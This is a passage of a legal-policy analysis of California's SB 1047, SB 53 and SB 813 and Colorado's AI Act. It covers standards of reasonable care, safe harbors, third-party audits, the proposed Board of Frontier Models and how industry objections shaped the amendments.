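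The requirement to "consider" NIST's guidance was weak, because a developer could have rejected most of the guidance and still complied, as long as it had given it real thought. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have needed evidence that the company never seriously looked at the guidance. A dated memo explaining why the engineers preferred a different test would probably have been an adequate defense.

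The duty to consider NIST's guidance could have mattered more in a dispute over reasonable care. If NIST had published a test for whether a model can attack a power grid, a developer that didn't use the test could hardly have claimed to be unaware of it and would have had to explain why it didn't use it.

This approach avoided some of the problems with Colorado's defense. A California developer would not have had to prove compliance with guidance that sets no threshold for compliance, and its case would not have depended on which version was the latest. If NIST had weakened its guidance, developers would have had less to consider but would still have owed reasonable care. However, a developer could have followed every document on the list without knowing whether that was enough.

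### Four considerations, none of them decisive

Section 22606(b) listed four things that were "relevant but not conclusive" when a court decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior, in quality and implementation, to those of developers of comparably powerful models
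- the quality and rigor of its work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risks of critical harm

A judge would have had to take these factors into account, but none could have settled the case. The NIST framework is not on the list, but it could easily have come up in court, because an expert witness asked to assess the quality of a protocol would probably have started by comparing it with published guidance.

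The list applied only to reasonable care, so it would not have helped a developer that broke a specific rule, such as the requirement to publish its protocol. It is less clear whether the list applied to section 22603(c), which banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That ban did not mention care. The attorney general could have argued that releasing a dangerous model violated it, however carefully the developer had tested the model. The developer would have replied that a risk is "unreasonable" only if a careful company would have recognized it.

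#### The tugboats without radios

The four considerations resemble the old rule in negligence law that an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defense. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather warnings that would have led them to seek shelter. Although most tug owners did not supply radios, Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs responsible because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful equipment. California judges today similarly instruct jurors that they may consider custom, but that it does not necessarily determine what was reasonable.

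SB 1047 was stricter than ordinary negligence law when a company broke its own rules. Courts usually treat a broken internal rule at most as evidence of carelessness, partly because they do not want to discourage companies from setting high standards. SB 1047 required a developer to implement its protocol as written, so breaking it was a violation in itself.

#### The bill's one true presumption

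SB 1047 did contain one presumption, but it concerned workplace notices. The bill would have required developers to tell employees working on covered models about their whistleblower rights. Under section 22607(d), a court would have presumed that a developer had done so if it sent every employee a written notice at least once a year and made sure that they all acknowledged it. The presumption would also have applied if the developer kept a notice posted in every workplace, gave new employees an equivalent notice, and periodically sent one to remote workers.

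The presumption covered only the duty to give notice, so it would not have helped a developer that put up posters and then fired a whistleblower. The attorney general could probably have rebutted it, for example by showing that contractors at another site never saw the posters. The presumption would have worked well because a judge can easily check whether a company put up a poster, while reasonable care with a dangerous model is much harder to reduce to a checklist.

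### A weak plan followed and a strong plan ignored

The developer in the grid attack had a strong protocol but skipped the cyberattack test it required. Suppose a rival has a weak protocol that tests hacking ability only with a multiple-choice quiz. The rival gives its model the quiz exactly as written, the model passes the safety threshold, and criminals later use it in a similar attack.

| Consideration | Rival: weak protocol, followed | Grid-attack developer: strong protocol, ignored |
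|---|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | Hurts | Helps |
| Whether the developer followed it | Helps | Hurts |
| Comparison with other developers | Hurts, unless their protocols are just as weak | Hurts on implementation |
| Rigor of the risk work | Hurts, because a quiz reveals little | Hurts, because it never ran the test |

A developer that tested its model's hacking ability only with a quiz could not have relied on compliance with its own safety protocol as a defense. Section 22603 required the protocol to contain protections that, if carried out, would satisfy the duty of reasonable care. It also required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find out whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. A model can do badly on a quiz about hacking and still be able to hack, so the attorney general could have argued that the developer was in violation from the day it began training.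 To make that case, the attorney general would have needed experts to testify that a better test existed and that a careful developer would have used it.

The case against the grid-attack developer would have been much simpler. A protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, so the attorney general could have found the gap by comparing the protocol with the test records. The protocol would also have been evidence that the developer knew the test mattered.

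A developer that skipped a test because its engineers had invented a better one would still have broken the rule about following its protocol as written, even though it had been more careful than it promised. The protocol had to describe how it could be modified, so the developer should have changed it first and published the redacted revision within 30 days. A judge would probably not have cared much about this violation, and there would have been no percentage penalty without harm or an imminent threat.

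Developers still had a reason to promise less, because every detailed commitment was one they might later break. SB 1047 partly addressed this by making the quality of a developer's safety protocol part of the test for reasonable care. A developer that made only modest promises would have weakened its case that it had taken reasonable care.

### Would comparison with rivals have made developers safer?

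Suppose five developers have similar models, and one starts hiring professional hackers to test whether its model can help them break into a simulated power grid. It has to publish a redacted protocol, so the other four can see roughly what it is doing. A court could then call any of their protocols "inferior". The attorney general could point out that a competitor managed to run the new test, without having to prove that the test is ideal. In *The T.J. Hooper*, only one line had equipped its tugs with radios, but that was enough to show that other owners could have done the same.

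The five developers could also all skip the test, and each could then say that its protocol is comparable to the others. None has much reason to go first, because the first developer pays for the test and must then run it as written or break the law. With so few companies, they could settle on a low standard just by reading each other's protocols, without a secret agreement.

The other considerations would have limited this, since a court could have found all five protocols poor. But a judge might have been reluctant to find that every leading developer was careless without an example of somebody doing better. Government testers or academic researchers could have provided one, and developers would have found it hard to ignore a test that NIST recommended because they had a duty to consider NIST's guidance. The comparison would probably have been good for catching a developer that fell behind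 the others, but it would have done less to improve the leaders unless somebody outside the industry kept publishing better tests.

A little evidence suggests that developers copy one another. Legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53, a later frontier AI law, that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice without any law requiring it, but that some developers' reporting was still inconsistent or insufficient. This suggests that publishing safety documents can become common practice among companies without good testing becoming common too.

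The comparison would also have been difficult to make in court. It covered implementation as well as quality, and a rival's redacted protocol reveals little about what its engineers do. The attorney general could have requested unredacted protocols from every developer, but a defendant would have needed a court order to see them, and its competitors would surely have objected that they contained trade secrets. The developer of the most powerful model might have had no comparable competitor.

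### What a clean audit was worth

From January 1, 2026, SB 1047 would have required a developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have had to check compliance with all of section 22603, including the duties of reasonable care, and not just whether the developer had followed its own protocol. The auditor would also have had to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance had real power, and the lead auditor would have had to sign the report.

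The Government Operations Agency's binding rules for these audits were not due until January 1, 2027, a year after the audits were to begin. Until then, the only standard was "best practices for auditors", and there may not have been many. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, quotes a letter in which four trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The groups were opposing an auditing bill, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But the committee's staff also concluded that the main obstacle to required audits was the lack of rules on who could conduct them and how.

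Under SB 1047, a clean audit report did not protect a developer. If the auditor had inspected the grid-attack developer in January and found nothing wrong, and the developer had then skipped the cyberattack test in March, the January report would have been accurate but would not have shown whether the developer was careful in March. If the auditor had instead come after March and missed the problem, and a clean report prevented lawsuits, the people hurt in the attack would have borne the loss from the auditor's mistake. The developer also chose its own auditor, and SB 1047 left most details of auditors' independence to the later rules.

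A clean audit report could still have helped a developer show that it followed its protocol and took its risk work seriously. It would also have made punitive damages less likely, since malice is hard to prove against a company that hired outsiders to check its work and did what they recommended. A bad report could have hurt the developer much more than a clean one helped. If the auditor had listed the missing test and the developer had left the model on the market for another six months, the attorney general would have had a signed document showing that the company had been warned.

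### SB 53 and promises developers write for themselves

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", their plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe their approach to ten subjects, including incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

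According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. SB 53 also has no general duty of reasonable care. Legislators mentioned "due care" in the findings, but the findings impose no duties.

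The rival with the quiz would therefore be much better off under SB 53. It would probably not have violated the law if its framework covered all ten subjects and it gave the quiz as promised, even if every other developer used a better test. The grid-attack developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This penalty, unlike SB 1047's percentage penalty, does not require harm or an imminent threat, so SB 53 is tougher on a developer whose skipped test is discovered early. After the attack, SB 53 is far more lenient, since the maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have been $20 million, plus damages.

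This gives developers a stronger reason to promise little. They can also weaken a promise, as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Embarrassment may discourage this, because customers, journalists and employees can read the justification. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about complying with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, but this does not stop a developer from openly promising very little.

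An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. According to the Assembly committee's staff, legislators dropped the audits and lowered the maximum penalty to address opponents' concerns. Developers now only have to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

SB 53 contains one real safe harbor, which covers reports of serious safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are roughly as strict as the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it does so. If it then fails to follow the document, it has violated SB 53, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that opted into it.

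SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, as SB 1047 would have done. A person injured by a model could therefore try to use the developer's published framework as evidence of negligence, and the developer could try to use it in its defense.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbor

In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed rewarding developers for submitting to outside checks. The March version of his bill, SB 813, would have had the attorney general approve private groups, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. McNerney's office described the standards as voluntary and promised certified developers "certain legal protections".

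The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield". If the model in the grid attack had been certified, the woman whose ventilator stopped would have lost her case against the developer even if she had proved that the developer carelessly skipped the test.

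The defense also covered companies that used certified AI. The committee's staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the developer liable. The staff worried that companies would avoid looking for dangers in certified products so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm on purpose, and that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for customers. They wrote that SB 1047 would have created a floor for AI governance, while SB 813 set a ceiling, because developers would have no reason to do more than stay certified.

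The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defense was unnecessary because courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards, and a company that had followed good ones could argue it had met its duty of care. This is essentially the rule from *The T.J. Hooper*, which lets a court reject a weak standard. Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce disliked vague terms such as "heightened care" and thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers. The trade group TechNet preferred established standards bodies such as ISO.

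In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. An injured person could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found "contrary to the presumption". The presumption would have been a small obstacle, since a person suing for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) of unknown but potentially significant costs for the state Department of Justice. The committee held the bill on May 23, according to the bill tracker Plural Policy.

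Amendments the following January removed the presumption. The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the defense first became a presumption and was then dropped. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the amended bill without explaining why McNerney dropped it. The most likely reasons are the objections from 2025 and the need to get the bill out of the Appropriations Committee, which passed the new version 5–2 on January 22. But the amendments also moved approval of certifiers from the attorney general to a new state commission, which may have mattered more to a committee concerned with costs. Removing the presumption did not satisfy TechNet, which complained that the bill now "lacks clear incentives".

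### What outside verification counts for now

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, after legislators had also dropped the commission. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, but those that do can pay market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

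In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, section 8898.4(b) makes the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". SB 1047 had used almost the same words for its four considerations. The provision probably changes little, because courts could already consider such audits, but it gives a developer a clear answer if an opponent argues that its audit is irrelevant.

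The wording is slightly odd because it makes the performance of an audit relevant without mentioning the result, though a judge would surely let both sides discuss whether the developer passed. SB 813 also provides that failing to comply with one of these standards does not create liability by itself. A developer that never hires an auditor has broken no rule, but if most of its competitors hire one, an injured person's lawyer could use that custom as evidence against the developer.

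Developers will therefore need some other reason to pay for verification. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough. That seems plausible for a company selling to hospitals or state agencies, which may ask for proof of an audit before signing a contract. It is less convincing for a developer whose customers mostly care about price and performance.

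On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill regulating AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires the Government Operations Agency to create a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, auditors must register before they sell or conduct any audit the law covers. They must also avoid financial and other interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

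Legislators weakened one of the auditor independence rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later still has a reason to be lenient.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles SB 53 but requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the governor signed it in July 2026 and the audits begin in 2028. That is a year before California has to open its registry of people qualified to do such audits. The auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although the profession is still working out what those are for AI.

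## SB 1047's oversight board and the amendments made after industry objections

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's rules on which AI models the bill covered and how outside auditors checked developers. Legislators first proposed the board in June 2024 to supervise a new regulator. In August, after objections from industry, they dropped the regulator, kept and enlarged the board, and softened several enforcement provisions. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, cautiously supported the amended bill, but most other opponents kept fighting it until Governor Newsom vetoed it.

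### Who would have sat on the board

Section 11547.6 of the California Legislature's final text divided the nine seats among three appointing authorities:

- The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community (people who share software or models that anyone can modify), one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
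- The speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members, who needed no particular background.

Members could not take instructions from anyone and could serve for up to eight consecutive years. But whoever appointed a member could remove that member at any time, which limited members' independence despite the ban on instructions. The governor also controls the Government Operations Agency, which would have written the rules that the board approved. The bill set no voting rule. If a simple majority was enough, the governor's five appointees could have approved the agency's rules on their own.

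The bill barred members from holding a financial stake in anything "subject to regulation by the board", which made the industry seat hard to fill. An engineer at OpenAI or Google could not have taken it, because a salary is a financial interest in the employer. An engineer who quit but kept company shares would also have been barred. The most likely candidates were retired executives who had sold their shares and founders of companies too small to train a covered model. Even these founders might have had a stake in the rules, since a startup that builds on a large developer's model wants that model to stay cheap and available.

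The ban was also vague, because the board would not have regulated anyone directly. The ban probably applied to developers of covered models and their auditors, since they would have had to follow the rules. On that reading, someone from a company just below the computing threshold could have voted on whether to lower it.

### What the board could approve

Every year, the Government Operations Agency had to prepare three things:

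- regulations updating the computing thresholds for covered models
- binding requirements for the outside audits of developers
- guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm

None of these could take effect without the board's approval. The board could not write its own versions, so if it disliked a draft, it could only reject it and wait for a new one.

The board could not license, investigate or fine anybody, and it had no formal say in whether the attorney general sued a developer. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and pointed out that it had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission before training a model.

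The board's most important job would probably have been approving the thresholds. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in June that the thresholds needed regular updates because a 10^25 model might one day be dangerous, or 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless.

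Fine-tuning was a harder problem. The original developer remained responsible for a modified copy of its model until somebody else's fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. But much less fine-tuning can change a model's behavior. The staff cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI had reported that fine-tuning began to change its models' behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that other people could change so easily.

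The agency could have raised or lowered the computing thresholds, but only legislators could have changed the $100 million cost floor. The bill would not have covered a dangerous model trained for $90 million, however low the agency set the computing threshold.

#### If the agency missed its deadline

If the agency had not adopted new thresholds before January 1, 2027, the original ones would have stayed in force until it did. The bill would therefore still have defined the models it covered even if the board had deadlocked.

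Even with the thresholds frozen, the bill's coverage would have changed as computing became cheaper. Once 10^26 operations cost $50 million, a developer could have used almost twice that many before reaching the cost threshold. A long deadlock would therefore have benefited developers whose computing costs were falling.

### Colorado's single rulemaker

The Colorado AI Act had the attorney general both write the rules and enforce them. California's SB 1047 divided the work among an agency to write the rules, a board to approve them, and the attorney general to sue over violations.

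Colorado's approach was simpler, and an official who investigates complaints learns which rules companies misunderstand. But a company that objected to a rule would have had to persuade the same official who might later sue it. In California, a developer could have taken its objections to the agency and then to the board, and the attorney general would have had no vote. However, the attorney general might then have had to enforce audit rules that made cases harder to prove.

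The split suited SB 1047 fairly well, because choosing a computing threshold takes technical knowledge that a prosecutor's office is unlikely to have. Colorado's open questions, such as what an impact assessment had to cover, were closer to ordinary consumer protection work. California legislators also required the agency to issue rules every year, whereas Colorado legislators only allowed rulemaking by their attorney general, who issued none.

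### How the bill changed

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times, five times in each house, after Senator Wiener introduced it on February 7, according to the amendment dates on the final text. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its coalition opposed the bill by March 26. Anthropic (2024) sent legislators a detailed list of proposed changes on July 23 and promised to support the bill if they adopted all of them. The table shows what happened to six of the main objections.

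| Objection | Raised by | Change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could not judge a model harmless before training it | California Chamber of Commerce | Limited duty exemption removed in June | Full duties for every covered model |
| A new regulator would have broad, vague powers | Anthropic | Frontier Model Division dropped in August | Agency rules that needed the board's approval |
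| Compliance certificates carried a risk of perjury charges | Anthropic | Replaced by a statement in August | A senior officer's signature |
| "Reasonable assurance" was too demanding for a young science | Anthropic | Became "reasonable care" in August | The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk |
| The state could seek large penalties before any harm | Anthropic | Percentage penalty limited in August to harm or an imminent threat | Injunctions before harm |
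| The Labor Commissioner could sue | Anthropic | Power removed in August | Employees' right to report to the commissioner |

#### The limited duty exemption

Under the April 8 version, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training. To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. By June, legislators had renamed this the limited duty exemption and changed the test to "reasonable assurance".

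The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22 because a developer had to decide whether a model was safe before training it, but had to train the model to test it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the chamber's comments, and its staff agreed that it was confusing to ask companies to assess a model that did not exist yet. But the chamber overstated the problem, because the April version let a developer qualify by determining that its model would perform worse than one already known to be harmless. A developer that could not qualify before training could try again afterward.

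The committee solved the problem by removing the exemption, but this gave the chamber less than it wanted. Every developer of a covered model now had to write a safety protocol and assess the risks, even if its model was plainly harmless.

The change also removed the closest thing SB 1047 had to a safe harbor for safety violations, and the final text contained nothing similar. Under the April text, a developer that made a good-faith mistake in its safety determination still counted as complying with that part of the bill if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other duties. This resembled the cure requirement in Colorado's affirmative defense, except that the developer did not also have to prove that it followed the NIST framework.

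#### The Frontier Model Division

The April version of SB 1047 placed the new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, in the state Department of Technology. Developers that did not qualify for the exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", which included applicable guidance from the division and from NIST, and industry best practices. This would have made NIST's voluntary guidance compulsory for those developers, but by July the bill only required developers to consider it.

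In June the Assembly committee moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and gave the division power over the computing thresholds. The committee created the board because the division would now decide both which companies the bill covered and how strictly to apply it. The board had five members at first.

Under the July 3 version, the division would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates, issued guidance and advised the attorney general on possible violations, and could have charged fees to cover its costs. Anthropic objected that a regulator with no experience building frontier models would set standards in a field that had no established best practices yet. It wanted legislators to delete the whole section and let the Government Operations Agency raise the computing threshold, so that the bill would cover fewer models over time.

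Legislators eliminated the division and split much of its work between the agency and the attorney general. The agency took over the thresholds and guidance, and its rules for auditors became binding. The attorney general received the safety reports but no longer had the division's advice. Nobody took over publishing anonymized incident reports, although developers now had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audits.

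Anthropic still worried that the agency's guidance could become compulsory in practice. If the agency had recommended a particular cyberattack test, a developer could legally have chosen another. But the auditor had to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and might have treated the agency's recommendation as the standard. The attorney general would then have received a report listing a violation. The board could have reduced this risk by rejecting audit rules that treated guidance as a checklist.

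#### Perjury

The July version required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime, although some opponents warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Executives still had some reason to be nervous, because they would have had to swear that their companies had met disputable duties, such as taking "reasonable" measures.

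The final text still required a signature on the statement but removed the reference to perjury. Because legislators also narrowed the civil penalties, a developer who lied in the statement might have faced little penalty if nobody was hurt. After a disaster, though, a knowingly false statement would have been useful evidence for punitive damages.

#### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

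In July, the bill required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer's model would not pose an unreasonable risk, but specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Anthropic argued that even this standard could lock companies into poor methods, because nobody yet knew which tests worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product.

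Suppose a developer runs every good test available, but the tests are too crude to show whether its model could help attack a power grid. The developer has been careful but may lack reasonable assurance. Under the final text, it could have met its duty of care by doing what a sensible developer would do with such poor tests. It might still have had to withhold the model, because the bill continued to ban releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

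Anthropic also asked legislators to make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The July version already contained a similar idea in its directions for the sample jury instructions that the division was supposed to draft. In August legislators moved it into the enforcement section as part of the four considerations for judging reasonable care.

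#### Penalties before any harm

Anthropic's main proposal was to replace most enforcement before a disaster with liability after one. Companies would write their own protocols, and a developer would share liability if a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged that courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack, but it argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse to help.

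The advantage of this approach is that the state does not have to choose the right safety tests in advance. But a developer worth $5 billion that causes $50 billion of damage cannot pay for most of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Anthropic thought its approach should appeal to people who doubted the risks, because they could choose not to guard against them "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would also endanger other people. The Assembly committee had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

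Legislators adopted part of the proposal, restricting penalties but also making injunctions easier to obtain. In the July version, the percentage penalty applied to any violation from 2026, while a court could order an injunction only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text swapped these conditions. If the developer in the grid example had skipped its cyberattack test and nobody had been hurt, the July version would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million but probably no injunction. The final text would have allowed an injunction but probably no penalty.

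In its August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) complained that the attorney general could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred, but described this power as much narrower than the earlier enforcement powers. That description was accurate for penalties, but the power to seek injunctions had become broader.

Legislators may have limited penalties more than Anthropic asked. In July the company wanted to keep some enforcement before harm occurred for developers that failed to publish a protocol or made false statements about it. The final text applied the new condition on penalties to those violations too.

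#### The Labor Commissioner

On July 3, legislators amended the bill to let the Labor Commissioner sue to enforce the whistleblower provisions where a violation also broke the Labor Code. Anthropic listed this among the new state powers it opposed, and the August amendments removed it, although employees could still report safety concerns to the commissioner.

### Which opponents changed their minds

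Anthropic's position changed the most. In its August letter, the company described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but did not firmly endorse it. Legislators had rejected Anthropic's requests to remove the customer checks for computing clusters, narrow the whistleblower protections, and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

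OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter sent the same day. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons risks are a national security matter, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was only partly fair, because OpenAI did name the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and the board. But it objected to the state having these powers at all, which no amendment to the penalties could have resolved.

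Meta and Google's opposition is harder to trace. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained to Wiener that the bill would require companies to meet "standards that don't exist" and objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". An article in ThePrint that also quotes Anthropic's August letter reports that Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns, but it does not mention either company changing its position.

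Investors also remained opposed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on August 2, before the main amendments that month, that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". The National Venture Capital Association joined a request for a veto in September, after the amendments.

#### The trade groups

In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged that the amendments had dealt with a few concerns, such as perjury, but told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups asked Newsom to veto it. They offered to support an executive order or another bill the following year, perhaps one that built on federal safety standards.

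Some of their objections were out of date or exaggerated. Both documents criticized a requirement for computing-cluster operators to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy a covered model", but that wording came from the April version. By July, legislators had changed "deploy" to "train", which narrowed the check. The groups also warned that critical harms included automated phishing campaigns, without mentioning that only a campaign with catastrophic results would have counted.

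They had a better argument about developers' responsibility for changes made by other people, such as somebody fine-tuning a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. The August amendments may have accidentally dealt with much of this problem. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Legislators probably meant that floor to decide when fine-tuning created a *new* covered model. Read literally, it also excluded a copy that somebody had fine-tuned for $50,000, although the original developer still had to consider in its protocol how other people might modify its model.

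Other groups continued to oppose the bill for different reasons:

- U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called its requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.
- The trade association NetChoice (2024) called the harms theoretical and complained of uncertainty about which models the bill covered.
- Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned of serious harm to open-source AI.
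- The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, repeated concerns that it had first raised in May, including that startups would lose access to advanced models.

House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote on August 19 that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but that the bill's basic approach still had substantial problems.

### Did the amendments weaken the bill?

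Wiener argued that the amendments made the bill more workable. In a statement quoted in Zeff's *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (2024), he called them reasonable and said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Zeff wrote that the bill now gave the state less power over AI labs. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* similarly concluded that the bill had become somewhat weaker.

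Bengio and colleagues called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation" on August 7, about a week before legislators agreed to drop the Frontier Model Division and narrow the penalties. If the earlier bill was the bare minimum, the amended version may have fallen short of it.

But several of the August amendments made the bill stricter. Legislators moved the first mandatory audits from 2028 to 2026, required developers to publish their protocols, and broadened the power to seek injunctions. On balance, the amendments weakened the state's ability to punish carelessness before a disaster but gave the public more information about what developers had promised.

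Legislators also reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, to a plan for designing one. This change was unrelated to enforcement, but R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists it among the reasons for a veto, because cheap computing power was one part of the bill that its critics liked.

The concessions did not increase support in the Senate. It passed an earlier version of the bill 32–1 and the final version 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

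### What Newsom objected to

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom wrote very little about enforcement and did not criticize the attorney general's powers, the size of the penalties, the audits or the whistleblower protections. He wrote that consequences for bad actors should be severe, "clear and enforceable", and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He mentioned the board once, as a body that would "oversee the development" of large models, which made it sound more powerful than it was.

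Governor Newsom objected mainly to the bill's choice of models. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether companies used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data. The trade groups had made a similar argument about size, but Newsom rejected OpenAI's central claim that California should leave these national security risks to the federal government.

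The amendments probably made the bill more vulnerable to the objection about size. The April version had no cost floor, and it also covered models trained with enough computing power to match the expected performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Later versions replaced that performance test with the $100 million floor. The Assembly committee's staff cited the floor as evidence that the bill was not onerous, but it would also have prevented the agency and the board from ever extending the bill to a cheap but dangerous model.

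The governor's point about how companies use AI applies better to discrimination, which Colorado's law addresses, than to the dangerous models covered by California's bill. A hiring tool can discriminate only when somebody uses it to make decisions about people, so it makes sense to regulate that use. A model that can explain how to attack a power grid is dangerous even if its developer sells it for homework help. Training cost is a crude way to identify such models, but a test based on "high-risk settings" would have missed many of them.

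In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations". Newsom then convened a group of experts to study frontier models, and their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. In August 2024, the company had described the safety protocols at the center of SB 1047 as "flexible policies" whose details the developer would decide.

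## Industry objections in Colorado and the 2026 law that removed the safe harbors

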